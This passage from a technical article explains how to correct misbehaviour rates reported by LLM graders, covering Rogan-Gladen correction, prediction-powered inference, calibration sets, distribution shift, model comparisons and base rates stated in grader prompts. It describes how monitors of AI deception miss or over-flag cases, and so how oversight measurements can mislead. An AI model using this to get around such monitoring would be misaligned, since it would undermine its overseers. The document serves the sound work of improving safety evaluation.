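$$\hat\pi=\frac{a-f}{s-f}=\frac{\text{apparent rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

For the 1,000 transcripts, the numerator is 0.067 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.017, and the denominator is 0.85. Dividing the two gives 2%, which is the true rate.

The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad cases at the same rate. When the true rate changes, the apparent rate changes by $J$ times as much. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the apparent rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.85%, or by about an eighth.

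### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The correction gave exactly 2% because the example used the grader's exact error rates. Suppose instead that the developer estimates the false positive rate from 100 transcripts that people have labelled good. If the grader flags 5 of them, the corrected rate is 2%. If it flags 3, the corrected rate is 4.3%, and if it flags 7, the corrected rate is below zero. A grader with a true false positive rate of 5% will flag 7 or more of 100 good transcripts about 23% of the time.

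The standard error of a specificity of 0.95 estimated from 100 cases is $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/100}$, or 2.2 percentage points. The correction multiplies this by $(1-\pi)/J$, which is 0.98/0.85, so this source alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 2.5 points, more than the 2% rate itself. Reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500 labelled good transcripts.

Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, give a confidence interval that covers both samples, the graded cases and the calibration set. With $n$ graded cases, $m_0$ labelled good cases and $m_1$ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

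$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first term comes from the graded cases, the second from the specificity and the third from the sensitivity. With 1,000 transcripts and 100 labels of each kind, they correspond to standard errors of 0.9, 2.5 and 0.07 points. Grading more transcripts reduces only the first error. Uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters because so few transcripts are bad.

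To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the count of graded cases. They also adjust the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. For the example, their 95% interval runs from 0 to 6.5%. An interval that didn't account for the calibration set would run from 0.2% to 3.8% and would wrongly seem to rule out a rate of zero.

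In their simulations with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the full interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values. They also tested the full interval on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini graded the same pairs of answers, and the intervals for six chatbots contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data. Those win rates are much closer to 50% than the rates of misbehaviour that safety evaluations look for.

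### How many good and bad cases to label

A calibration set doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad cases. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate grader and a fixed number of labels, the interval is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\frac{1-a}{a}\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-s}}.$$

They suggest first labelling about ten cases of each kind to get rough error rates for the formula. In the example, the formula gives a ratio of about 10 good transcripts to each bad one, so a developer with 200 labels should spend about 182 on good transcripts and 18 on bad ones. This lowers the standard error due to calibration from 2.5 points to 1.9. The formula uses the apparent rate, which is a poor substitute for the true rate when most flags are false. Using 2% instead would raise the ratio to about 35 but lower the standard error only slightly further, to 1.8 points.

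Good cases are also easy to find, since almost every transcript in a random sample is one. Finding 18 bad cases by random sampling would mean reading about 900 transcripts.

Anyone who can pay for human labels could instead skip the grader, label a random sample and report the share that is bad. At a base rate of 2%, 100 random labels give a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the correction with 100 labelled good transcripts. Lee and colleagues work out when the grader is worth using, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of cases. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% at a base rate of 50%, and above about 98% at a base rate of 2%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

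### Prediction-powered inference and more efficient estimators

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the apparent rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the graded cases, and the developer measures how far the flagged share in that sample exceeds the share that is really bad. Subtracting this excess from the apparent rate in the full set gives the estimate:

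$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}}=a-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j-y_j),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the grader flagged case $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 if people called it bad. Suppose that 10 of 500 labelled transcripts are bad, and the grader flags 9 of those and 25 of the others. It has flagged 6.8% of the sample when 2% was bad, an excess of 4.8 points. If it flags 6.7% of the full set, the estimate is 1.9%.

Nothing here is divided by $J$, so a weak grader doesn't inflate the error as much. But plain PPI still starts by counting every flag as one bad case, which is a bad guess when three flags in four are false. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the grader an adjustable weight, $\lambda$:

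$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}}=\bar y+\lambda\,(a-a_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the bad share of the labelled sample and $a_{\text{cal}}$ is its flagged share. A $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the grader and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives plain PPI. In the running example the best value is about 0.27, if the graded set is much larger than the labelled sample. This is the precision of a flag (27%) minus the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad (0.2%).

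*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with one based on the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to the estimator with the smallest variance achievable in large samples. This estimator uses the labelled sample to learn the probability that a case with a given verdict is bad, replaces each verdict with that probability, and averages over all cases. In the example, 6.7% of transcripts get a probability of 27% and the other 93.3% get 0.2%, which again averages to 2%. The estimator also includes a term that corrects for any remaining error in the labelled sample.

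Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, this estimator is exactly as efficient as PPI++ with the best $\lambda$, and as maximum likelihood, which fits the base rate and both error rates together. Plain PPI is less efficient, and Rogan-Gladen is the least efficient unless the grader is perfect. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, calculated from their variance formulas for the example grader with 500 random human labels and an unlimited number of graded transcripts.

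| Method | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.24 | 0.63 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| Plain PPI | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator or maximum likelihood | 1.17 | 0.55 |

On a balanced set, every method beats human labels alone, and the efficient ones nearly halve the error. At a base rate of 2%, Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI do worse than human labels alone, and the efficient methods lower the error by only about 12%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both columns, but it is less useful at the 2% base rate because so many of its flags are false.

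Real graders can be much weaker. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbots people preferred, where one of the two was always Claude Opus 4. $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the data as the calibration set, the 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for the efficient methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, which covers most of the possible win rates. The calibration sets had only 41 to 49 labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would give widths of about 0.24 to 0.26, slightly narrower than the efficient methods gave. The efficient methods did well mostly because they relied so little on the graders.

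### Choosing which cases people label

These calculations assume that people label a random sample, but the grader is more useful for choosing which transcripts they label. Suppose they label 204 flagged transcripts and 296 unflagged ones, and the developer weights the two groups by their shares of the full set. At a 2% base rate, the standard error falls to about 0.33 points, roughly half the error from random labelling. However, the 296 unflagged transcripts will contain fewer than one bad transcript on average, so the estimate of how many bad transcripts the grader misses is crude, and the usual intervals are unreliable for counts that small.

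Pinterest uses a similar idea every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the system draws items with a probability proportional to the score times the number of views. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so that risky items don't count for more than they should. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. A poor risk score makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

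### When the calibration set has a different mix

PPI and the efficient estimator need labelled cases from the same population as the graded ones. Many calibration sets don't meet this requirement, because developers collect bad examples on purpose. Suppose a developer calibrates the example grader on 500 good and 500 bad transcripts. The grader flags 47.5% of this balanced set, although 50% is bad, so PPI adds the 2.5-point difference to the apparent rate of 6.7% and returns 9.2%. The efficient estimator uses the grader's 95% precision on the balanced set and returns about 15%. Rogan-Gladen uses only the sensitivity and specificity, which are the same in the balanced set and the graded population, and returns the correct 2%.

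This is why Lee and colleagues claim that their method remains unbiased under distribution shift. The claim covers label shift, in which the share of bad cases changes but the grader's error rates on good and bad cases stay the same. In their simulation, half the test answers were correct, while the correct share of the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed accurate. Strictly, the estimator is unbiased only if the error rates are known or the calibration set is large.

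The claim doesn't cover changes in what the good or bad cases look like. If the new transcripts are longer, or contain more harmless behaviour that resembles deception, the false positive rate may change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's rate, and then combining the results.

The two papers are therefore compatible, although one recommends the estimator that the other ranks last. The efficient methods are better when the labelled cases are a random sample of the graded population, but Rogan-Gladen is safer when the labelled set has a different share of bad cases, provided that the grader's error rates on that set also hold for the graded population. Chen and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

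### Putting bounds on the error rates

With few human labels, maximum likelihood can give implausible estimates of the grader's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit these rates to a plausible range in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use the human labels to compute a 75% credible interval for the sensitivity and another for the false positive rate, then find the most likely base rate with both rates inside their intervals. If the grader had flagged 5 of 98 good transcripts, for example, the false positive rate would have to lie between about 3% and 9%. More labels make the intervals narrower.

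The method accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which the developer fixes both error rates at single values. If those values are wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, and it shrinks the advantage in variance. Fixing the rates therefore helps most when labels are scarce.

They also show that, for small errors, a wrong false positive rate biases the result $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as much as an equally wrong sensitivity, which is 49 times as much at a base rate of 2%. The simple Rogan-Gladen correction behaves similarly. If the example grader caught only 60% of bad transcripts instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected rate would be 1.3% instead of 2%. If it flagged 7% of good transcripts instead of the assumed 5%, the corrected rate would be 4.3%.

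Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Splitting the cases by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately raised the reduction to as much as 30%. They took the bounds from the same labels that the likelihood already uses, a case their theory doesn't cover. Bounds from an earlier, larger validation of the grader would add information, but only if the grader's error rates had not changed since.

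### Comparing two models

Calibrating a grader on one model and applying the same correction to another can mislead developers about which model misbehaves less. Rogan-Gladen doesn't require labels from each model, but the grader's false positive rate may differ between them. Suppose two models both deceive users in 2% of transcripts, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the first model's honest transcripts and 7% of the second's. A correction calibrated on the first model gives estimates of 2% for the first and 4.3% for the second. In general, a difference of $\delta$ between the false positive rates adds about $(1-\pi)\delta/J$ to the estimated difference between the models, so the error is larger with a weaker grader.

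Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where this reversed the result. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and two larger models graded the answers. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key to compute the true difference in accuracy, which was 4.8 points in Gemma 3's favor. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals.

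| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as grader and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4, and its intervals still excluded zero. Both graders were far worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen, and for Gemma 4 it was 0.18 and 0.53. With separate calibration, Rogan-Gladen was no longer falsely confident, but its intervals were too wide to use. PPI++ favoured the right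 model but overstated the difference by about ten points.

Using another model's labels in PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that the estimate would then be unbiased only if the weight $\lambda$ equaled $1/J$, which would make PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In the biology test, the intervals for the difference excluded zero, so a developer who checked would have been warned. In the mathematics test, those intervals included zero and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, yet the shared correction still made Gemma 3 appear worse by 9 and 6 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Passing the check therefore doesn't make a shared calibration safe. The check also needs labelled answers from both models, which offsets some of the labelling saved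 by sharing a calibration.

These results come from two small models and a few school subjects. They show that a corrected comparison can be more misleading than a raw one, but not how often this happens.

### Graders that flag nothing, and very rare behaviour

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because the gate flagged nothing, the apparent rate is zero and the numerator of the correction is $-f$, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. If the gate cannot flag such defects at all, $s$ and $f$ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

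A reported rate of zero is informative if the grader's sensitivity is known and well above zero. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 flagged none of 1,000 transcripts, the true rate would very probably be below about 0.33%. The sensitivity of Zhang and colleagues' gate was not known. The gate also ignored the language model's quality scores and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none. This result is a good reason to check that a reported rate uses the grader's verdicts, but it is weak evidence about how much the language model misses.

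When the true rate is low, false positives can make up most of the flags. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the grader and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect.

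The first condition is hard to check for the rarest violations. For a measured rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 labelled good cases with no false flags. Reviewing the flagged items takes much less work. If the grader flags 95 of 50,000 randomly chosen items and people confirm 45 of them, the confirmed rate is 0.09%, and dividing by a sensitivity of 0.90 gives 0.1%. This method doesn't require the false positive rate, but it still depends on the sensitivity. With 45 confirmed cases, the estimate has a margin of error of about 30% either way.

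### Whether the error rates stay constant

The Rogan-Gladen estimator works across different base rates only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same as in the calibration set. Fiedler's graders had different error rates on two models' answers to the same questions. In Kim and colleagues' tests of citation checking, GPT-5.1's error rates changed on newer papers, and Claude Opus 4.7's changed within a few months.

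Leaving near-misses out of the calibration data can make a corrected rate much too high. Suppose a developer uses Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression to detect hijacked agents, but calibrates it only on plainly benign sessions, of which it wrongly flags 11.8%. On the benchmark's full mix of benign sessions, which includes near-misses, it wrongly flags 19%. With a sensitivity of 77% and a true attack rate of 2%, it would flag about 20% of sessions, and the corrected estimate would be 13%. The interval around that estimate covers only sampling error, so it could be very narrow and still exclude the true rate.

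The bad transcripts themselves can also change when the base rate does. If safety training removes the most blatant deception first, the remaining bad transcripts will be subtler and the grader's sensitivity will fall. A rate corrected with the old sensitivity would then exaggerate the improvement. Under label shift alone, bad transcripts become fewer but stay just as easy to recognise, which is probably uncommon after a deliberate attempt to reduce them.

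Measuring the grader's error rates on current traffic is safer than assuming they stay constant. Pinterest sends human reviewers a random part of each day's sample, drawn in the same way as the rest, so the error rates apply to what users see. Dobi and colleagues also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until someone has checked it, because false positives push a low rate upwards. To check it, staff rerun the labelling on the same items, and experts review the flagged items that affect the estimate most. The grader also needs to be recalibrated after any change to its prompt, because even a sentence about the base rate can shift its criterion.

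All of these methods also assume the human labels are correct. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently checked 80 conversations for defects. One found 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If the people who label a calibration set miss bad cases, some of the grader's correct flags will count as false positives, and the corrected rate will come out too low. Having several people label each case, with a rule for settling disagreements, reduces this error but won't catch defects that everyone overlooks.

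### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting graded results, and the problems above suggest a few additions. A report of a graded rate should state:

- the population, the behaviour counted as positive, and how people decided the true labels
- the grader's version and prompt, and the dates of the grading and the calibration
- the raw flagged share alongside the corrected rate, with the name of the correction
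- the calibration results as counts, such as 5 flags on 100 good cases, so that readers can work out the uncertainty themselves
- how the calibration cases were chosen, and whether they came from the same traffic and the same model as the graded ones
- an interval, and which sources of error it includes
- for a comparison, the error rates for each model separately, and the difference in $J$ with its interval

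For the running example, this would mean reporting that the grader flagged 67 of 1,000 transcripts and, in calibration, 5 of 100 good transcripts and 90 of 100 bad ones. The corrected rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 6.5%, so the data don't establish that the behaviour occurs at all. If a developer needs a firmer answer, the easiest next step is for someone to read the 67 flagged transcripts.

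## Whether and how to make a grader use the base rate

A developer who knows that about 2% of transcripts are bad can state that rate in the grader's prompt, adjust the grader's scores for it afterwards, or train a model to use base rates better. Sometimes the right choice is not to use the rate at all.

### Individual cases and totals

Deciding a single case requires the posterior probability, which depends on the base rate. If a flag can lead to a suspended account or a rejected paper, someone has to account for most flags being false when the behaviour is rare.

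Using a base rate is a drawback, however, when estimating totals. A grader that leans toward an expected rate will keep reporting something close to it after the real rate has changed. Suppose the example grader assumes a base rate of 2% and so gives a probability of 27% to each transcript it would flag and 0.2% to each of the others. If the true rate rises from 2% to 10%, the average of these probabilities rises only from 2% to 3.8%.

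Stating a base rate also changes the grader's sensitivity and specificity, because it moves the criterion. The table shows a grader with $d'=2.93$ that follows Bayes' rule exactly and flags any transcript it considers more likely bad than good. The last column gives the share it flags in a set where 5% of transcripts are bad.

| Stated rate | Criterion | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share flagged |
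|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.93 | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 1.33 | 0.55 | 0.3% | 3.0% |

The transcripts and the grader's ability to tell them apart are the same in every row, but the share flagged varies almost fourfold. If a developer told the grader that one model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts and another in 10%, the second model would look worse even if both misbehaved equally often. The Rogan-Gladen correction won't fix this if the prompt has changed since calibration. If the error rates were measured with a stated rate of 10% but the verdicts were given with a stated rate of 2%, the correction would estimate 2.2% when the true rate is 5%.

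Updating the base rate in the prompt to match the share of transcripts the grader flags makes things worse. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the prompt initially states 10%. The grader flags 2.8% of transcripts. If the developer puts 2.8% in the next prompt, the grader flags 1.6%, and after several rounds the figure settles at about 1.1%, roughly half the true rate.

But stating a rate in the prompt damages corrected totals only if the stated rate changes. If the prompt stays the same, so do the error rates in each row of the table, and Rogan-Gladen recovers the true 5% from every row. A strict criterion can even help when the behaviour is rare, because it leaves fewer false positives to correct for. With 1,000 labelled good transcripts and a true rate of 2%, uncertainty about the false positive rate gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points in the 50% row and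 0.3 in the 2% row.

Developers who are tracking a trend or comparing models should therefore keep the prompt fixed, most simply by leaving the base rate out of it. For a decision about a particular case, the rate has to be applied exactly once. If a grader that was told the 2% rate gives a transcript a probability of 16%, and a reviewer then adjusts for the same rate again, the 16% wrongly drops to 0.4%.

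### Applying the rate after grading

Keeping the base rate out of the prompt and applying it to the scores later can serve both purposes. The method comes from work on classifiers that face label shift, also called prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained in normal times, which should diagnose a disease more readily during an outbreak.

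Let $q$ be the grader's score for a case, read as a probability, $\pi_0$ the base rate that the score assumes, and $\pi_1$ the base rate where the developer uses the grader. The adjusted score $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A score of 0.90 from a balanced set becomes about 0.16 at a base rate of 2%, by the same conversion applied earlier to a precision of 90%. The adjustment subtracts 3.89 from the log-odds of every score, so it never changes their order.

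*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows why a calibrated score can be adjusted for a new base rate. The score combines the base rate with a part that depends only on how often good and bad cases receive that score. If this second part is the same in the old and new populations, one can divide out the old rate and multiply in the new one.

*Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this situation from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability that a given input is bad does not. Suppose an AI company's users start sending more coding requests, and deception is more common in coding transcripts than in others. The overall rate of deception rises, but a given coding transcript is no more likely to be deceptive than before. A calibrated score therefore stays correct, and adjusting it for the new overall rate would make it wrong.

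### Whether graders' scores are calibrated

The adjustment needs calibrated scores, which means that 90% of the cases scored 0.90 in the original set must be bad. Suppose a grader is overconfident and gives 0.99 to cases that are bad only 90% of the time. At a base rate of 2%, the formula turns 0.99 into 0.67, but the right answer is still 0.16, so the reviewer would wrongly believe the transcript was probably bad.

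Overconfidence seems to be common. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested the calibration of 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on JudgeBench, a benchmark for graders. Its measures included expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A low error on this measure isn't quite enough for prior adjustment. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes calibration for each class from calibration of confidence in the top answer. Pooling a grader's "bad" and "good" verdicts can hide overconfidence in one behind underconfidence in the other, and prior adjustment depends only on the score for "bad".

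A developer can first recalibrate the scores using labelled cases. The simplest version fits a straight line that converts the grader's log-odds into calibrated log-odds. The slope corrects general overconfidence, and the intercept corrects any constant bias, including any base rate implicit in the grader's scores. After this step, $\pi_0$ is the share of bad cases in the labelled set.

A recalibration fitted on one task may not suit another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this kind of transfer and notes that earlier studies of graders' confidence had not tested it. A developer who recalibrates a grader on chat transcripts should check the recalibration on records of coding agents before using it there.

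When the behaviour is rare, small differences between the highest scores also cause large differences in the adjusted probability. At a base rate of 2%, a score of 0.98 on the balanced scale becomes 50%, and 0.995 becomes 80%. Checking that the grader can tell these two levels apart would take several hundred labelled cases with scores in that narrow range. If the grader rounds its probabilities to the nearest 5%, then at the same base rate 0.95 becomes 28%, while 1.00 stays at 100% however rare the behaviour is, with no possible values in between. Log probabilities of the answer words, where a developer can get them, avoid the rounding but still need recalibration.

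If the new base rate is unknown, the developer can estimate it from the scores. A standard procedure starts with a guess, adjusts the scores to it, averages the adjusted scores, and uses that average as the next guess. In the earlier example, where the true rate had risen from 2% to 10%, successive averages are 3.8%, 6.0%, 7.8% and 8.9%, approaching 10%. Feeding back the share of flags didn't work, but this procedure does because it uses the probabilities and accounts for the strength of the evidence behind each one. It still relies on the grader's error rates staying the same.

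Turning the adjusted probability into a flag is a separate step, which ordinary code can do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well models do it themselves. They gave GPT-5.5 a probability and the costs of each kind of mistake, and asked which action to take. With medium reasoning effort, it reliably chose the cheaper action. With reasoning switched off, it did so only 87% to 90% of the time. The rule is to flag when the probability exceeds

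$$\tau=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}},$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false flag, the threshold is 10%, and the transcript at 16% deserves a flag even though it is probably fine. Keeping this rule in code also lets the developer change the costs later without grading anything again.

### Stating the rate in the prompt

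Stating the rate takes one sentence and no labelled data, but its effect is hard to predict. Laubrock's models gave a stated rate anything from almost no weight to nearly four times the correct weight. In principle, a developer could measure a grader's weight and state a different rate to compensate. If the true rate were 2%, a grader with a weight of 0.5 would need to be told 0.04%. But the weights varied with the wording and the kind of text, so the adjusted rate could easily be wrong for new material.

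Counts help people with Bayesian problems, so a prompt might say "20 of every 1,000 conversations" instead of "2%". There is little evidence that this helps models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *CogBias*, a benchmark of cognitive biases, that counts reduce base-rate neglect in language models. But they cite a paper that they describe elsewhere as a study of syllogisms, which are logic problems without frequencies.

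Araya told two chatbots to use natural frequencies on the puzzle about the cat and the hidden card. Gemini restated the 90% as a share of 100 scenarios but left other figures as percentages, and reached the right answer by a faulty argument. ChatGPT got the correct probabilities from Bayes' theorem, then solved the puzzle again by counting 1,000 cases, which added nothing to its answer.

Counts may also help less in grading than in textbook problems. People benefit from counts that combine the base rate with the evidence, but "20 of every 1,000" gives only the base rate. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to add something like "15 of the 20 deceptive conversations include a false claim about a test, and so do 10 of the 980 honest ones". A grader that found such a claim could then work out that the odds of deception were 15 to 10. Providing these counts requires labelled data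 on each kind of evidence, and most transcripts contain evidence that nobody has counted.

The argument for letting the grader reason first is stronger. Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome. Each model estimated the probability that a new case was positive and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to label it positive given stated costs. In the simplest version, the cases had no features, so the table was a list of 50 outcomes and the correct probability was their base rate.

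With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made no serious mistakes on tables with zero or one feature. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made none at high effort. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose actions that didn't fit its own stated probabilities, even on tables with no features. A grader could have the same fault, giving a sensible probability when asked for one but a poor verdict when asked only for a verdict.

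Reasoning helped less as the tables became more complicated. With five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost accuracy at high effort, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. Part of the loss came from ambiguity in the task, because the models had to work out from the table that only the number of features present affected the outcome. The losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the same tables by a rule that used the exact combination of features. Grading a transcript is harder in this respect, since the grader has no table showing how often each kind of evidence appears in bad cases.

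Prompting older models to reason often helped little. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models that had to infer travellers' preferences from the flights they chose. Asking the models to reason step by step brought no meaningful improvement, and neither did presenting the flights as plain numbers. The models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were not trained to reason at length, so these results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues.

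Warning a grader about bias in general is a poor substitute for giving it the base rate. In Huang and colleagues' tests, prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on judgment problems by 4.4 percentage points, although similar prompts greatly reduced the tendency to pick whichever option came first. The 4.4-point drop is an average over problems involving base rates, anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number), sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, so it doesn't show how the prompts affected base-rate neglect.

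Alloula and colleagues found that most graders kept most of their verdicts whatever context the researchers added to the prompt. This can be correct, since a base rate should change a verdict only where the evidence is fairly balanced, but developers still need to check whether a rate they state has any effect. No published study seems to have given current graders the same rate as a percentage and as counts, with and without reasoning, and measured how much weight they gave it each time. With an open model, the test would need little more than four versions of a prompt and a few hundred transcripts.

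### Training a model to reason with probabilities

Several recent methods change the model instead of the prompt. None of the studies described here tested its method on grading.

Qiu and colleagues' method, Bayesian teaching, trains a language model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In their flight task, a simulated traveller has fixed preferences about features such as price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three new flights, then sees which one the traveller chose. The Bayesian program starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice.

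The researchers trained one copy of each model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the travellers chose. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B after the last round. Random guessing would score 33%. All the training used the flight task.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
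| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian program itself scored 81% on flights. Llama 3 8B improved about as much as Gemma, from 38% to 75%, and Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 37% to 68%. The models learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong in the early rounds. This is probably because a guess reflects what the evidence so far supports, while the correct answer may depend on a preference the traveller hasn't yet revealed.

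Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal representations of these models. The Bayesian-trained Gemma chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct choices. The researchers also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from its middle layers, and these estimates were closer to the program's than those in the other copy. Transferring them to the other copy improved its choices, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained model. Training had therefore changed both what the model inferred and how it used the inference.

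For a grader, the main limitation is that the models were never told a base rate. The program began with equal probabilities for all preferences, and other starting points worked about as well for training. The models learned to carry conclusions from one round to the next, which is a use of priors, but they didn't learn to combine a number in the instructions with evidence in a text. Training a grader to do that would require examples with known posteriors and many different stated rates. These would have to be synthetic, because the posteriors for real transcripts aren't known. The improvement on online shopping, where the products were real, suggests that such training might transfer to real transcripts.

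The training experiments in Sun and colleagues' study come closer to grading. In one, Qwen3-8B read artificial clinical notes, estimated the probability of a respiratory infection, and decided whether to refer the patient for further evaluation. The notes came from a statistical model of symptoms, so the researchers knew the correct probability for each. They rewarded the model either for accurate probabilities, with

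$$r=1-(\hat p-p^*)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is its estimate and $p^*$ the correct probability, or for good decisions, or for both.

Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities but had a smaller effect on decisions it made in a separate conversation. Rewarding it for good decisions improved its decisions but left its probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. If a developer trains a grader only on yes-or-no verdicts, the verdicts may therefore improve, but the grader's probabilities may remain too inaccurate to adjust to a new base rate. Mixing both kinds of training example improved both probabilities and decisions, whether or not the model could see its own probability estimate when deciding.

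*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. The training rewarded correct answers as well as reasoning that accounted for more of the evidence and that moved from the evidence to the explanation. Across 11 new tasks, including medical exam questions and murder mysteries, accuracy averaged 7.4 points higher than before training and 2.7 points higher than after training that rewarded only correct answers.

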